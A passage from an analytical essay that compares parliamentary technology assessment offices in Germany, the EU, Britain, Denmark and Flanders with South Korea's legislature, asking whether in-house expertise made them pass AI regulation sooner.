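Part of the delay comes from the way members choose topics. By July 2024 they had picked twelve new ones from suggestions by committees and parties, and those fill the programme into 2026. Planning that far ahead suits a study of forests better than one of AI. Then the early election of February 2025 interrupted contact with members, and the monthly meetings resumed only in September. Short studies may solve some of this, and the programme that the committee approved in June 2026 includes new AI projects, according to TAB. But someone in parliament still has to request a study. The office's staff had been following research on AI language models before ChatGPT, but the request for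 a study came only after millions of people had tried it.

### What the European Parliament added to the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025, five months before California's law on frontier models took effect. Among legislatures with a technology assessment office, the EU's is the strongest candidate for having acted early on AI risk.

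The European Parliament can't introduce EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does that. It appointed a group of 52 outside experts on AI in 2018 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so it had no specific rules for models that can be used for many purposes. STOA, the Parliament's technology assessment panel, had published its essays on advanced AI three years earlier.

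| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | STOA publishes four essays on whether to fear AI |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act, without specific rules for general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Member governments agree a version that covers general-purpose systems |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on the makers of "foundation models" |
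| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |

The governments' negotiators drafted rules for general-purpose systems during 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before Parliament wrote its own. Parliament's version went further. It would have required developers of foundation models to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, meet data standards and register their models. Makers of systems that generate text or images would also have had to disclose which copyrighted works they trained on.

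In November 2023 the German, French and Italian governments tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Two of those countries have parliamentary technology assessment offices, and Germany's had published the ChatGPT study seven months earlier. The study couldn't bind the German government, and the Bundestag doesn't vote on EU regulations.

The final Act kept binding rules, in two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk.

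It is hard to establish how much of this came from Parliament's own advisers. Its research service published a short briefing on general-purpose AI in March 2023, while the committees were still writing their amendments. There seems to be no public record connecting a particular duty to that briefing or to a STOA study. Members' assistants and political group staff did much of the detailed negotiation, and they had to read the briefings alongside the companies' objections and the governments' text.

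The strongest evidence for in-house expertise here is that the European Parliament rewrote its position on the AI Act within about six months of ChatGPT's release to cover foundation models, which the original proposal had missed. Staff who already understood the Act and had some idea of what a foundation model was must have helped. But ChatGPT had also made the gap obvious, and Parliament could respond quickly because the Commission had already proposed a bill in 2021 that it could amend.

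### Britain has the experts and no law

The UK is the clearest counterexample. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) had been advising members for more than three decades when ChatGPT appeared, and the House of Commons science committee asked the government for a narrow AI bill in August 2023. A new government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

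Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to create an AI regulator without government backing. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed within weeks, when the general election ended the Parliament. He reintroduced it in 2025. In Britain the government controls most debating time in the Commons, so a member's bill rarely becomes law without ministers' support.

UK ministers had plenty of expertise to draw on. According to Transformer, the government's AI Security Institute has exemptions from civil service pay limits to attract leading researchers, and the technology department brings in people from industry for a year at a time. The institute tests the most capable models before and after release. Few governments have had better technical information about AI, yet the UK chose voluntary cooperation with the companies over a law.

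The experts may have given ministers good reasons to wait. Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily, and officials may have feared losing it. Ministers also had many reasons to wait that didn't depend on technical advice, including hopes for investment and the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation.

### South Korea passes a law without such an office

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It mostly promotes the AI industry, but it also requires labels on AI-generated content, sets duties for high-impact uses such as health care, and requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage safety risks. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

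South Korea's National Assembly has a general research service, which opened in 2007 and resembles the Congressional Research Service, and a small futures institute founded in 2018, but no close equivalent of OTA. Technology assessment is done mainly by the executive, through an agency under the science ministry that has done it since the early 2000s. The Assembly therefore had in-house researchers to consult, but its expertise looks more like Congress's than the Bundestag's.

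Assembly members introduced the first AI bills in 2020. A committee merged several in 2023, but the combined bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the law, which both main parties supported. With so many sponsors, it is hard to tell who supplied which idea or what the research service contributed. By the time it voted, the Assembly could also study the EU's finished AI Act. As in Illinois and New York, having a text to borrow from probably made up for some of the missing expertise.

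### Offices that closed

Denmark and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, both gave up their parliamentary offices in 2012. Their reasons resemble those in Washington in 1995.

The Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology in 1986 and made it permanent in 1995. In November 2011, after the heads of the other offices learned that the board might be dropped from the 2012 budget, the European network EPTA (2011) protested in an open letter to all members of the Danish parliament. The minister for research still introduced the repeal bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), on 1 February 2012. That June the board became a private foundation funded by outside projects, with an expected turnover of about €1.2 million a year. A parliamentary committee continued some cooperation with the foundation and wanted it to stay in the network.

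According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, Danish politics had divided into two hostile blocs over the previous ten years. Members talked less across the divide and had less use for independent assessments, and their requests for hearings fell sharply in the last five years. Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, suggests that the board had also become so established as an institution that few members of the public actively defended it.

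The Flemish office was smaller, with four to six researchers. In October 2011 the Flemish parliament's leadership decided to close it at the end of 2012, reasoning that parliament shouldn't pay for research that others could do better. Members planned to get advice from a committee of politicians and scientists instead, as in Catalonia, but according to EPTA they soon dropped the idea. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and much of the budget to a technological institute outside parliament.

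Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues compare Flanders with Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*. A Walloon advisory council took on technology assessment in 1994 and gave it up in 2002 without ever receiving a formal request from the region's parliament or government. Delvenne and colleagues conclude that technology assessment is less neutral than its practitioners like to think, because particular parties tend to support it. A bill to create a Walloon office had support from several parties but lapsed in 2014, when the parliament dissolved before committees could pass it.

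Nobody seems to have measured whether either closure changed what the Danish or Flemish parliament passed, or when. Delvenne and colleagues explain why offices open and close. A newer Danish project, University of Copenhagen's *Fremtiden for videnskabelig rådgivning i Danmark* (2025), studies how ministries and parliament use scientific advice today. Researchers could use Danish parliamentary hearing records for a study like the one of House witnesses after OTA closed, but hearings began to decline before the board closed, so the effect of the closure would be hard to isolate.

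### Why the comparison is weak

| Legislature | Technology assessment office | AI law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | STOA, since 1987 | AI Act, adopted in 2024 |
| Germany | TAB, since 1990 | Covered by the AI Act |
| Denmark | Public board until 2012 | Covered by the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | POST, since 1989 | No government bill |
| South Korea | None; general research service | AI Basic Act, passed in 2024 |
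| US Congress | OTA until 1995; GAO team since 2019 | No AI risk law |

Legislatures with and without technology assessment offices are among both the early and late regulators of AI, and there are too few of them to say more. Germany and Denmark also aren't separate early regulators, because all 27 EU countries have the same AI Act, on the same dates, whatever their parliaments know about AI.

The bigger difficulty is that legislatures differ in who writes the laws. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, while Congress has to write laws itself. In Britain, Germany and the EU, the executive decides whether there will be a bill. A parliamentary office can improve amendments and help members question ministers, which may produce a better law, but it has little control over when the law arrives. Technical staff in ministries and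 the Commission probably matter more for timing there, although Britain shows that they don't guarantee a law.

The European record is also a limited guide to Washington. An American OTA would advise the people who write the bills, so it might have more influence than its European counterparts do.

Comparing EU countries is a fairer test, because their parliaments differ in expertise but faced the same law and deadline. Every member country had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, which usually required a national law. Denmark appears to have been the first to pass its law, in May 2025, 13 years after abolishing its public technology assessment board. Germany, which has one of Europe's best-established technology assessment offices, missed the deadline.

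Two countries are too few to settle the question, and Germany's early election is a much more likely reason for its delay than anything its experts did. A researcher could compare all 27 EU member states to check whether parliaments with technology assessment offices passed these laws sooner, after allowing for elections and the number of officials working on AI in each government. But the result would still mostly reflect how quickly governments draft routine legislation. A more informative approach might be to examine what each parliament changed in its government's draft and whether its own staff suggested the changes.
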